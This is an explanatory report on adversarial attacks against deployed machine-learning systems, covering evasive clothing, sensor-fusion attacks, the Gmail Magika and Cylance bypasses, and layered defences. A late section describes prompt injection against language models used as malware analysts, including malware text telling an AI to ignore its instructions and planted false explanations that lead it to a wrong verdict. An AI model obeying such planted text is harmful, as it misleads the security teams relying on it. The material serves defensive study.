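A security camera takes input from anyone who walks past it. Its operator can put the network connection behind a firewall, but a firewall can't filter the light entering the lens, and the camera has to respond to strangers to be useful. Attackers can therefore deceive systems like this without an account. CERT/CC gives the example of specially made eyeglass frames that cause face-recognition software to identify the wrong person, even across many photographs in different lighting. In January 2020, researchers deceived Tesla's autopilot with images from a projector, which a drone can carry, much as others had with stickers the year before.

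The physical world also makes attacks harder. A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles, and the attacker can't adjust it after every failed attempt.

### The T-shirt that hides its wearer

Spring and colleagues used a printed T-shirt as an example to work out what defenders could do about a flaw in particular trained models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the shirt in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) and tested it on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, two widely used object detectors. These detectors draw a box around each possible person and score the box. In this experiment, they reported a person only if the score reached 0.7, and a computer program searched for a printed pattern that would keep the wearer's score low.

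Other researchers had already hidden a person behind a patterned sheet of cardboard, but that pattern worked badly on cloth, which wrinkles as people move. Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt deforms and included this in the search. Without that step, the success rate against YOLOv2 in simulation fell from 74% to 48%. They then filmed people walking, one of them in the shirt, and counted the video frames in which the attack worked:

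| Detector | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Average | Average for the cardboard pattern on a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% | 18% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 14% |

The shirt worked well only within about 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of straight ahead. It succeeded in 32% of frames when the wearer sat down. In simulation, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

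These are rates per frame, and a person usually stays in view for many frames. If each frame were independent, someone with a 57% chance of going unseen in one would have only a 0.4% chance of going unseen in ten:

$$0.57^{10} \approx 0.004$$

Detections in real frames are not independent, since the detector may miss a wearer who stands still at a favorable distance in every frame. Even so, raising the alarm after a single detection protects much better than waiting for several in a row, though it causes more false alarms.

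### Where an operator could intervene

Of the five places to intervene that Spring and colleagues named, their specific suggestions for the T-shirt concern the environment and the sensor. The other rows show how the rest of the list might apply to it:

| Place | Possible measure against the T-shirt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Require a uniform, and have people enforce the rule | Impossible on a public street |
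| Sensor | Use infrared cameras | Attackers can make patterns that show up in infrared |
| Software before the model | Detect or blur suspicious patterns | Attackers can prepare for the filter |
| Run-time monitoring | Compare the number of people detected with a count at the door | Needs a second source of information |
| Software after the model | Never start a dangerous machine just because the detector reports an empty room | Slows down ordinary work |

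Requiring a uniform is the most reliable of these measures where an employer can insist on it, but a shop can't tell its customers what to wear. A guard only has to notice a shirt that isn't the uniform and doesn't need to recognise an adversarial pattern. Spring and colleagues specify that the check should not involve machine learning.

An operator might also move the cameras to film people from the side, but this would help only against older designs such as the 2019 shirt, which failed from that angle. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes shirts, skirts and dresses covered entirely in a pattern that could hide people from several viewing angles.

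### Infrared cameras

A thermal infrared camera records heat, so ink that fools an ordinary camera has little effect on it. Spring and colleagues suggested switching to thermal cameras because a pattern of hot and cold areas is harder to make than a printed T-shirt, but researchers soon found ways to make such patterns.

In the first, clumsy attempt, a person held up a board of small light bulbs, which reduced a thermal detector's performance by 34.48%, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) replaced the bulbs with pieces of aerogel, a very light insulating material, attached to clothing. This lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, by 64.6%. Clothing with a random pattern lowered it by 28.3%, and fully insulated clothing, which simply hides body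 heat, by only 22.8%. Most of the effect therefore came from the arrangement of the insulation.

That clothing took seven people 15 days to make and looked strange. The same group's newer version has squares of aerogel on the inside and looks like ordinary clothing. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors against the more recent detector YOLOv9, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for randomly placed squares. The 2022 and 2026 experiments used different measures, so the difference between 64.6% and 80.11% doesn't measure how much the attack improved.

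Infrared cameras are still a reasonable workaround against someone who has bought a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, but they offer much less protection against an attacker who knows about them and is willing to make clothing that evades infrared detection.

### Two cameras at once

Using both kinds of camera looks safer, because an attacker would have to fool both. The benefit depends on whether they fail together. If one camera misses a person with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the person with probability

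$$p_1 \times p_2$$

In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) filmed five volunteers with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. When the volunteers wore ordinary clothes, a detector using the visible images missed them 9.4% of the time, and one using the thermal images missed them 11.6% of the time. If those errors were independent, both detectors would miss the same person about 1.1% of the time.

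An attacker can make both detectors fail at once, however. The team made clothes from printed fabric and thin aluminium film. Each spot has either ink, which affects the visible image, or film, which affects the thermal one, and a program chose the two patterns together. The volunteers walked at distances of 2 to 15 metres and faced in all directions. The team also tested detectors that fuse the two images, meaning that they combine them to reach one answer:

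| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible images only | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal images only | 11.6% | 64.4% |
| Fuses the raw images | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Fuses partly processed images | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Fuses the two final decisions | 15.3% | 79.2% |

The fused detectors did worse than either single detector, even with ordinary clothes, so fusion doesn't guarantee better results. The table doesn't prove that fusion is harmful, though, because the single detectors used a newer model, which may explain the difference.

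An operator could keep the two detectors separate and raise the alarm if either finds someone. Based on the figures in the table, both would miss the wearer between 25.6% and 61.2% of the time, depending on how often their mistakes coincide. That is probably better than fusing them, but the operator would also get both detectors' false alarms.

The team tried eight defences, including image compression, adversarial training and three methods designed for object detectors, but the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. Keeping the choice of detector secret may not help much either. In simulation, clothes designed to fool several detectors hid the wearer from four others between 76.4% and 99.0% of the time.

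### Cameras, lasers and radar on cars

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Engineers have long treated this combination as a general defence, assuming that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. A sticker barely affects LiDAR because it changes an object's colour but not its shape, whereas changing the shape affects both sensors.

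Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to make a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken. They tested it and two other kinds of object in 100 recorded road scenes each, and more than 91% of attempts hid the object from the combined system. They also 3D-printed the objects. A real LiDAR on a car missed one of them in 107 of 108 frames, and a miniature version escaped both sensors 85% to 90% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

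Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the perception software and could record images and laser measurements of the chosen road beforehand. These conditions are hard to meet, but objects designed to attack one fusion system also worked against another about 75% of the time.

Adding radar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues attacked the LiDAR, camera and radar of a real test vehicle together. Two small, cheap objects were enough to continuously hide another vehicle from the test vehicle.

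Sometimes an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes printed patches that affect only the camera in systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. The patches reduced the average accuracy score across five such systems from 0.824 to 0.353. The systems relied too heavily on the camera for the correct LiDAR measurements to compensate.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles and found that most looked at a single sensor and only a few examined sensor fusion. They also found little testing in real conditions and no defences that properly account for whether the sensors agree. With so little evidence, it is hard to say how well fusion protects the cars now on the road.

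### Attacks on commercial cars

Commercial cars have resisted attacks on traffic-sign recognition better than laboratory results would suggest. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands against published attacks. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars. They had no access to the cars' software and designed the stickers using public machine-learning models.

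Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the attacks that did work succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions, so the low average understates the risk to people who drive the affected cars.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low rate is that once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed. An attack that hides a real sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that shows a fake one has to work only once. If an attack works with probability $q$ at each of $n$ independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability $q^n$ and shows a fake one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which is also the formula for repeated attempts against a filter.

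Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each one would keep it hidden throughout in only 35% of cases. An attack that shows a fake sign 10% of the time at each one would show it at least once in 65% of cases. Real moments are not independent, but the gap between the two results is large enough to matter. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some hiding attacks with claimed success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

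This memory is ordinary software placed after the model, one of the five places on Spring and colleagues' list. The manufacturers may well have added it for reasons unrelated to security. It is a cheap workaround and seems effective against hidden signs, but it makes fake signs more dangerous. A car that brakes or changes speed in response to signs therefore needs another check on them.

### A simple backup controller

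Software that runs after the model can also take control away from it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at the Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, does this with three parts. A complex controller, which nobody has been able to verify, normally runs the system. A simple backup does less, but engineers have verified that it is safe within stated conditions. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Engineers also call this approach run-time assurance.

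The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$, the monitor and brakes take time $t$ to respond, the brakes slow the car at rate $a$, and the designers want a margin $m$ in front of any obstacle. The monitor must switch when the distance to the obstacle falls to

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of half a second, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, this gives

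$$d = 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 20 metres away, the car would hit it at about 31 km/h. On a wet road that halved the braking rate, the monitor would have to switch at 47 metres. The calculation doesn't involve the neural network, so nobody has to verify the network, but the designers must know the state of the brakes and the road.

They also need an accurate distance. If the monitor gets it from the same camera and LiDAR software that missed Cao and colleagues' traffic cone, it will calculate that the road is clear and never switch. **The monitor must not depend on the fooled sensor**, or on any software that the same manipulation can fool. A separate radar would work against an object that fools only cameras and LiDAR, but perhaps not against the objects that Zhu, Miao and colleagues built to fool all three.

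Sometimes the sensor works correctly but the model misinterprets its data. The altered cone still reflects laser pulses, but the neural network fails to recognise the reflections as an obstacle. A monitor with a cruder rule, such as braking for any solid group of reflections in the lane, might stop the car without identifying the object. It would probably also brake for a cardboard box, and an attacker could still fool it by shining false laser pulses at the sensor.

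Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which resembles a Simplex backup when it uses its own radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues doubt that it would reliably defeat their attack. They cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time, and they note that a car may be hit from behind if it stops suddenly. An attacker can also trigger the backup deliberately. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on cameras and LiDAR that creates a convincing fake obstacle, and a cautious monitor would stop the car for it. Simplex can keep a deceived controller from causing one kind of accident, but only if the backup has a safe action available.

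### Restricting where the system operates

The same formula shows why it helps to drive slowly. If the monitor's own sensor is reliable only up to 20 metres, the designers can set $d$ to 20 and solve for the speed:

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12} + 2 = 20 \quad \Rightarrow \quad v = 12 \text{ metres per second}$$

The car could then travel at up to about 43 km/h on a dry road. A manufacturer can build such a limit into the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to drive itself. Ordinary software can enforce the speed limit and check the vehicle's position against a map of permitted roads.

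Restricting the location also limits who can supply input. In a fenced mine or warehouse, the operator decides who comes in and what they bring, much as a company decides which computers may reach its SMB server. An outsider can't easily leave a strange traffic cone in the road, or collect the recordings that Cao and colleagues' attacker needs to prepare one. Dishonest staff and contaminated deliveries can still get in. On a fixed public route, the operator can't control who is present, but can store the position of every permanent stop sign so that the vehicle stops even if its camera misses one. Someone has to update the stored positions whenever the signs change, and they don't cover temporary signs.

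Similar restrictions help protect face recognition. At a staffed entrance, a guard can ask people to take off their glasses before they look at the camera, which defeats the eyeglass frames without changing the model. A bank that checks customers' faces through their own phones can't do this, because the attacker controls both the room and the camera.

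## Systems whose job is to judge hostile input

An email provider can't shield its spam filter from spammers, because the filter exists to examine messages from strangers. Programs that look for malware, phishing sites and fraudulent payments have the same problem. CERT/CC wrote in 2020 that such tools face adversarial input "as part of their designed tasking". A bank that distrusts face checks over customers' phones can ask people to come to a branch, but the operators of these tools can't stop adversaries from sending input to the model. Instead, they add other checks around the model and try to correct its mistakes quickly.

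Attackers don't have to keep their changes to a file small. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm.

The attack still has to work, though. A spam message must be readable, a phishing page must persuade someone to type a password, and a fraudulent payment must reach an account the thief can use. Checks on these requirements are especially useful because an attacker can't avoid them without giving up the purpose of the attack.

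### From arrival to decision

Suppose an employee receives an email with an invoice attached. A program compares the attachment with signatures, which are fingerprints or fragments of known malware. A model then scores the file's features, such as the text it contains. If the score is inconclusive, the detector may open the file in a sandbox and watch what it does. It may also check reputation data, such as the age of the sender's domain name. An analyst reviews some of the remaining uncertain cases, and the operator can remove a message from inboxes later if it turns out to be hostile. The order of these checks varies between products.

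| Layer | What it can catch when the model is deceived | How an attack can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Attacks that somebody has already reported | The file is new or sufficiently altered |
| Sandbox | Harmful behaviour, whatever the file looks like | The malware waits, or detects that it is in a sandbox |
| Reputation data | Attacks from new or suspicious senders and sites | The attacker has hijacked a trusted account |
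| Analyst review | Tricks that an experienced person recognises | The model is confident, so nobody reviews the case |
| Later correction | Copies that recipients have not yet opened | The first victims have already opened theirs |

The sandbox helps because it provides different evidence, namely how the file behaves when it runs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) notes that adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that examines only behaviour. The same code might well mislead a model that reads the file without running it.

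A fraud detector has no file to run, but the bank can hold a suspicious payment and ask the customer to confirm it through another channel. It can also compare the payment with the customer's past ones, which a thief can't rewrite. Correcting mistakes later is slow here, because some customers notice a fraud only when they read their statements.

Operators can't use every layer on every item. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues say that the most advanced malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on everything, and analysts cost even more. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied a security company's phishing detector that was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Experts had to check these by hand, about 290 a day.

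Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook detects spam. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning works best in the last one, which few events reach. The final decision depends on several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected it.

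### A misrouted file in Gmail

Layers add less protection when one of them decides what the next one examines. Gmail checks attachments for signatures, then identifies each one's file type and sends it to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public, is one of the programs that identify file types. Google says it sends 11% more files to specialised document scanners than earlier rules did.

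An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else may not have to deceive the PDF scanner at all. If the detector sends a malicious file to the wrong scanner with probability $r$, the wrong scanner never recognises it and the right one misses it with probability $m$, then the file gets through with probability

$$r + (1-r)\,m$$

With a scanner that misses only 5% of malicious files, a 90% chance of misrouting would let 90.5% through.

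Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues had full access to the model because Gmail used the same weights that Google had published. They tested seven common file formats, altering only bytes that could change without damaging the file. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify files 90% of the time. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

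The other layers did make the attack harder. The team had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus products didn't recognise and mislead conventional file-type checks. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail otherwise seemed to send the file to the PDF scanner without running Magika. Without that ending, some recipients' computers might not open the file.

Keeping a retrained model private would have helped a little. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time when the team prepared them on one substitute model, and more often when it used several. Adversarial training against changes of 15 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, a large loss for a service that handles billions of emails.

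Google instead changed both the model and the software in front of it. In the deployed system, a program scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key, using a weakened form of the AES cipher, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. CERT/CC had warned that pre-processing fails once an adversary knows about it, but an adversary can know this method without knowing the key. Even when attackers used 512 substitute models, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

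Having to change fifty bytes may not hinder an attacker much, since most common formats leave room to alter more than 1,000 bytes near the start of a file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that enough changes, even random ones, can still mislead the new model. They aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system. Once writing malware that the PDF scanner misses is easier than fooling Magika, hardening Magika further gains little.

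### Cylance and Proofpoint

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify programs. The product was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game because, according to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had marked some of the game's files as safe, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers appended text from the game to malicious files, without rewriting the malware itself, and the product then classified most of them as harmless.

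Skylight reported, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that this attack worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests and disputed the description of the attack as a "universal bypass". But even at 50%, an attacker with several malicious programs would soon find one on which the attack worked.

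Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the researchers published their findings, and installed it on customers' machines automatically. The patch changed the model by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate and by detecting when certain features had too much influence. Outside the model, it added checks for tampering to the parser, which extracts the features from each file.

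Cylance declared the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) agrees that the patch should stop the published attack, but says that the remaining features almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to devise others. CERT/CC inferred this from attacks on face recognition and self-driving cars rather than from testing the patched product. In its terms, Cylance fixed the bias towards one game and mitigated the wider weakness. CERT/CC therefore recommended installing the patch and also having a mail server, web proxy or network monitor check files. It also advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

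Proofpoint, which sells email security, responded to a flaw in its mail filter almost entirely by changing the system around the model. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that the filter put its scores in email headers. Anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the model, learn from it which features improved a score, and write emails with those features.

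Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw low in severity (3.7 out of 10) and announced no change to the copied model. It advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses, because otherwise another server might return the message to its sender with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from all messages. Proofpoint added that most customers used a second scoring engine, which adjusted to each recipient in real time, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

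These measures made new scores harder to collect and an old copy less useful. Attackers still had the scores they had already collected, and customers who relied on the first engine alone had less protection. Proofpoint made removing the scores optional, although it said removing them would not make the product less effective. It seems to have done this mainly because some customers used the scores to see how the filter had judged a message.

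### Retraining faster than attackers adapt

Cylance told CERT/CC that its models were "living models" that needed periodic retraining. Biggio and Roli call this approach reactive defence. The operator tries to notice new attacks early, retrains the model often on recent examples, adds new features where the old ones are no longer enough, and has experts check the model's decisions. Organisations can find new attacks by sharing samples or by running honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that attract attackers.

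Spammers and the makers of spam filters have been adapting to each other for decades. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005, they began putting their messages inside pictures, which text filters couldn't read. Filter makers responded with signatures of known pictures and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random visual noise to defeat both, so filter makers trained models on the pictures' visual features. Image spam later declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

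Biggio and Roli think reactive defence can sometimes be more convenient and effective than trying to prevent every possible future attack. Its main limitation is that it can't stop an attack nobody has encountered before. If an attacker sends $v$ messages a minute, the number that arrive before the defence adapts is roughly

$$v \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{update}})$$

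where the times are those needed to notice the attack, label examples of it and update the detector. At 1,000 messages a minute, a total delay of five minutes lets 5,000 through, and a delay of three days lets through 4.3 million. Proofpoint's five-minute updates shorten only the last of the three periods. An attack on a single company may go unnoticed for months, however quickly the operator can install an update.

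*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends simulating attacks before they happen. It also mentions a theoretical result that, in some simplified settings, a model that keeps learning from attacks can do about as well as one designed in advance to resist them.

Frequent retraining is expensive. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that retraining a model to remove a vulnerability may cost a lot, make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs or not be feasible. When an organisation updates its models continuously, an update may stop either an attack or a mitigation from working.

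Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the model, because they wrote many of the training examples. Biggio and Roli describe an attack in which spammers fill their messages with words common in legitimate email. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate email. Other researchers misled a detector of unusual network traffic by adding meaningless traffic to its training data.

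Shared samples carry a similar risk. Some people accused the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab of trying to make its competitors' products raise false alarms by uploading misleading samples to VirusTotal, a service that many security companies use. Kaspersky denied this. The case shows how such poisoning could work, but does not establish that it happened.

Mistakes can also reinforce themselves without deliberate poisoning. If the operator treats every message without a complaint as harmless, each successful but unreported attack becomes an example of harmless mail, and the next model may be more likely to let similar messages through. An operator can reduce these risks by limiting how much any one source contributes to the training data, and by testing each new model on a fixed collection of messages labelled by experts. If the new model does worse, the operator can keep using the old one.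 But a fixed collection gradually becomes outdated and won't reveal poisoning that affects only a new kind of message.

### What attackers actually do

The attacks that researchers study most may not be the ones detectors face most often. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused a real incident. They also looked at the phishing samples that had left the commercial detector uncertain, and the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They published screenshots of 100 others that seemed designed to evade detection, and found that the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

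This is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but the sample could easily have missed sophisticated attacks. It contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, whereas Biggio and Roli argue that a capable attacker would try to make the model confidently wrong. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

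Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries was a poor guide to effort. Academic papers rarely consider that effort. Of the 88 papers they found on attacking or defending models at four leading security conferences, only three put a price on an attack, and none included the cost of human work.

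*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. Cylance and Proofpoint also learned of flaws in their products from researchers. However, Musser and colleagues report some evidence that real hackers have exploited weaknesses in deep learning systems, and they expect such attacks to become more common where attackers stand to gain from them.

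In 2025, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues still knew of very few cases in which real adversaries had used gradients to harm a working system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier options. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and adds no new survey of attackers. It argues that attackers rarely have access to a detector's internals and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

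That assumption about access was wrong for Gmail, where anyone could download Magika's weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues present Magika as a case in which a gradient attack is easier than disguising malware well enough to pass a specialised scanner. Defenders can reasonably prioritise defending against easy, familiar tricks, but they should check whether a published or copied model has made a more technical attack easy too.

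### Language models as analysts

Some security teams now ask a language model to assess suspicious files or alerts. Attackers can write instructions to the model, since a malicious file can contain any text and a log of failed logins may contain usernames the attacker chose. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the model can't skip the text because it may be evidence.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described an early example, malware known as Skynet, which contained text telling any AI that analysed it to ignore its previous instructions. The attempt failed against the language models the company tried, and the malware looked like an experiment or an isolated component. The author's reason for including the text is unknown. Eli Smadja of Check Point, quoted in the AI Incident Database, called the malware "naive" but expected attackers' methods to improve.

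*ALIBI* (2026) demonstrates a subtler method. Text in the file describes the program as a legitimate security tool and offers innocent explanations for functions that often appear in malware, without giving the model any instructions. The model follows its developer's instructions and produces an orderly analysis, but reaches the wrong conclusion because it relies on a false account of the evidence.

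A filter that looks for commands would find none in such a file. Marking the text as untrusted data may not help, because the model is supposed to draw conclusions from that data. Preventing the text from triggering actions is not enough either, because the attacker may only want a false verdict.

A better protection is to check claims in the file against evidence that its author doesn't control. If a program is labeled as coming from a known security company, ordinary software can check whether that company signed it. Running a supposed security tool in a sandbox can reveal that it steals passwords.

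The operator can also let the language model raise a file's risk score but never lower it, so that a false explanation can't override a warning from another layer. But this rule also stops the model from dismissing the false alarms that overwhelm analysts, which is why many teams want one. A compromise is to let the model close an alert only when the file's signature and its behaviour in the sandbox both support the harmless explanation. A convincing story in the file would then not be enough to close an alert. However, fewer alerts would be closed automatically, and an attacker could still write malware that behaves well until it leaves the sandbox.

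## What organisations do in practice

Few organisations seem to have a plan for a machine-learning flaw that nobody can fix. Developers often invent their own limits, and many vendors don't say whether they want to hear about such flaws. The public system for tracking security flaws now covers prompt injection in particular products, but not the underlying weakness in the models. Each organisation therefore has to record for itself which systems are exposed, what protects them and when to switch them off.

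### What practitioners report

In the best-known study, from 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. Three organisations said they secured their ML systems and 22 said they didn't. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Every organisation considered the security of its AI important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

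Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks because large companies had released them. Ten organisations rented models from cloud providers, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. An engineer was more realistic and didn't expect any system to be immune, but wanted to know how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be.

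The study included no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. The average company was probably less prepared than those interviewed. The interviews also predate LLM agents, so they are now mainly useful as history.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. It surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a 2023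 conference, so these findings are weak evidence at most.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that developers without formal guidance on AI coding assistants devised their own precautions. They restricted the agent's permissions, wrote configuration files to constrain it, reviewed changes one by one, or asked the assistant about remaining security problems once the code worked. Less experienced developers mostly did none of this. According to the study, the precautions were effective where developers used them, although asking the assistant to check its own work still relies on the model.

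Several other interview studies from 2026 cover narrower groups:

- For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August. They asked how well people understood what agents did on their computers and how they responded to permission requests.
- *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who monitor organisations for attacks. The researchers kept the questions open because it was unclear whether such teams were using language models at all.
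- *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) concerns shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use informally, outside the organisation's controls. Researchers interviewed 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Shadow AI is a problem for any workaround, because a security team can't isolate a system it doesn't know about.
- For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), researchers asked 42 risk and safety professionals whether and how they monitored AI incidents. They did this between January and April.

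Interviews like these can show how people reason about a defence, but the samples are too small to estimate what share of organisations use it, and nobody seems to have measured that share well.

Security companies publish larger numbers, but they have products to sell and may be counting something else. Expel, which sells security monitoring, tracks more than 1,250 published flaws connected with AI products and puts the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2%. Its figures come from published flaws rather than a survey of organisations, so they leave out attacks that exploit unpublished weaknesses, probably including many prompt injections.

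### Which flaws vendors accept

A vendor's disclosure policy tells outside researchers how to report a flaw and which flaws the company wants to hear about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 of them, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws at all. Those 48 policies accepted some types much more readily than others:

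| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model makes something up) | 1 | 6 |

Eight vendors excluded flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact, and seven because they considered the behaviour normal for a model. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaw. Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks, writing that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

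Some policies accept a strange answer as a flaw only if it leads to something worse, such as a change to a victim's account or data. This is reasonable because a vendor can often prevent the change even if it can't prevent the answer. A customer who wants the vendor to act should therefore report what an attacker could achieve, with steps to reproduce it.

Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws don't treat them as trivial. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most, and four paid less. But the policies show only what companies say they will accept, not how quickly or how well they respond.

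### The proposal to give ML flaws CVE identifiers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published flaw a number, such as CVE-2020-0796 for the SMB flaw, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Much security work depends on these numbers. Scanners use them to look up which flaws affect a piece of software, and US government rules require civilian agencies to patch "known" flaws, which people usually take to mean flaws with a CVE identifier.

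Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if ML flaws got identifiers too. They hoped this would help researchers who attack models communicate with the people who run them, but they found several problems.

Under the programme's rules in 2020, a flaw in a specification gets a single identifier if nobody can use the specification securely. Gradient descent fits that description, but somebody also has to be responsible for the repair. Nobody owns gradient descent, whereas the MD5 hash function was published by a standards body.

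**Severity.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by its reasonable worst case. An algorithm can be part of almost anything, so its worst case is very bad. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could act over the internet without logging in and make a car crash. Suppose the same flaw is in an app that sorts holiday photos for registered users:

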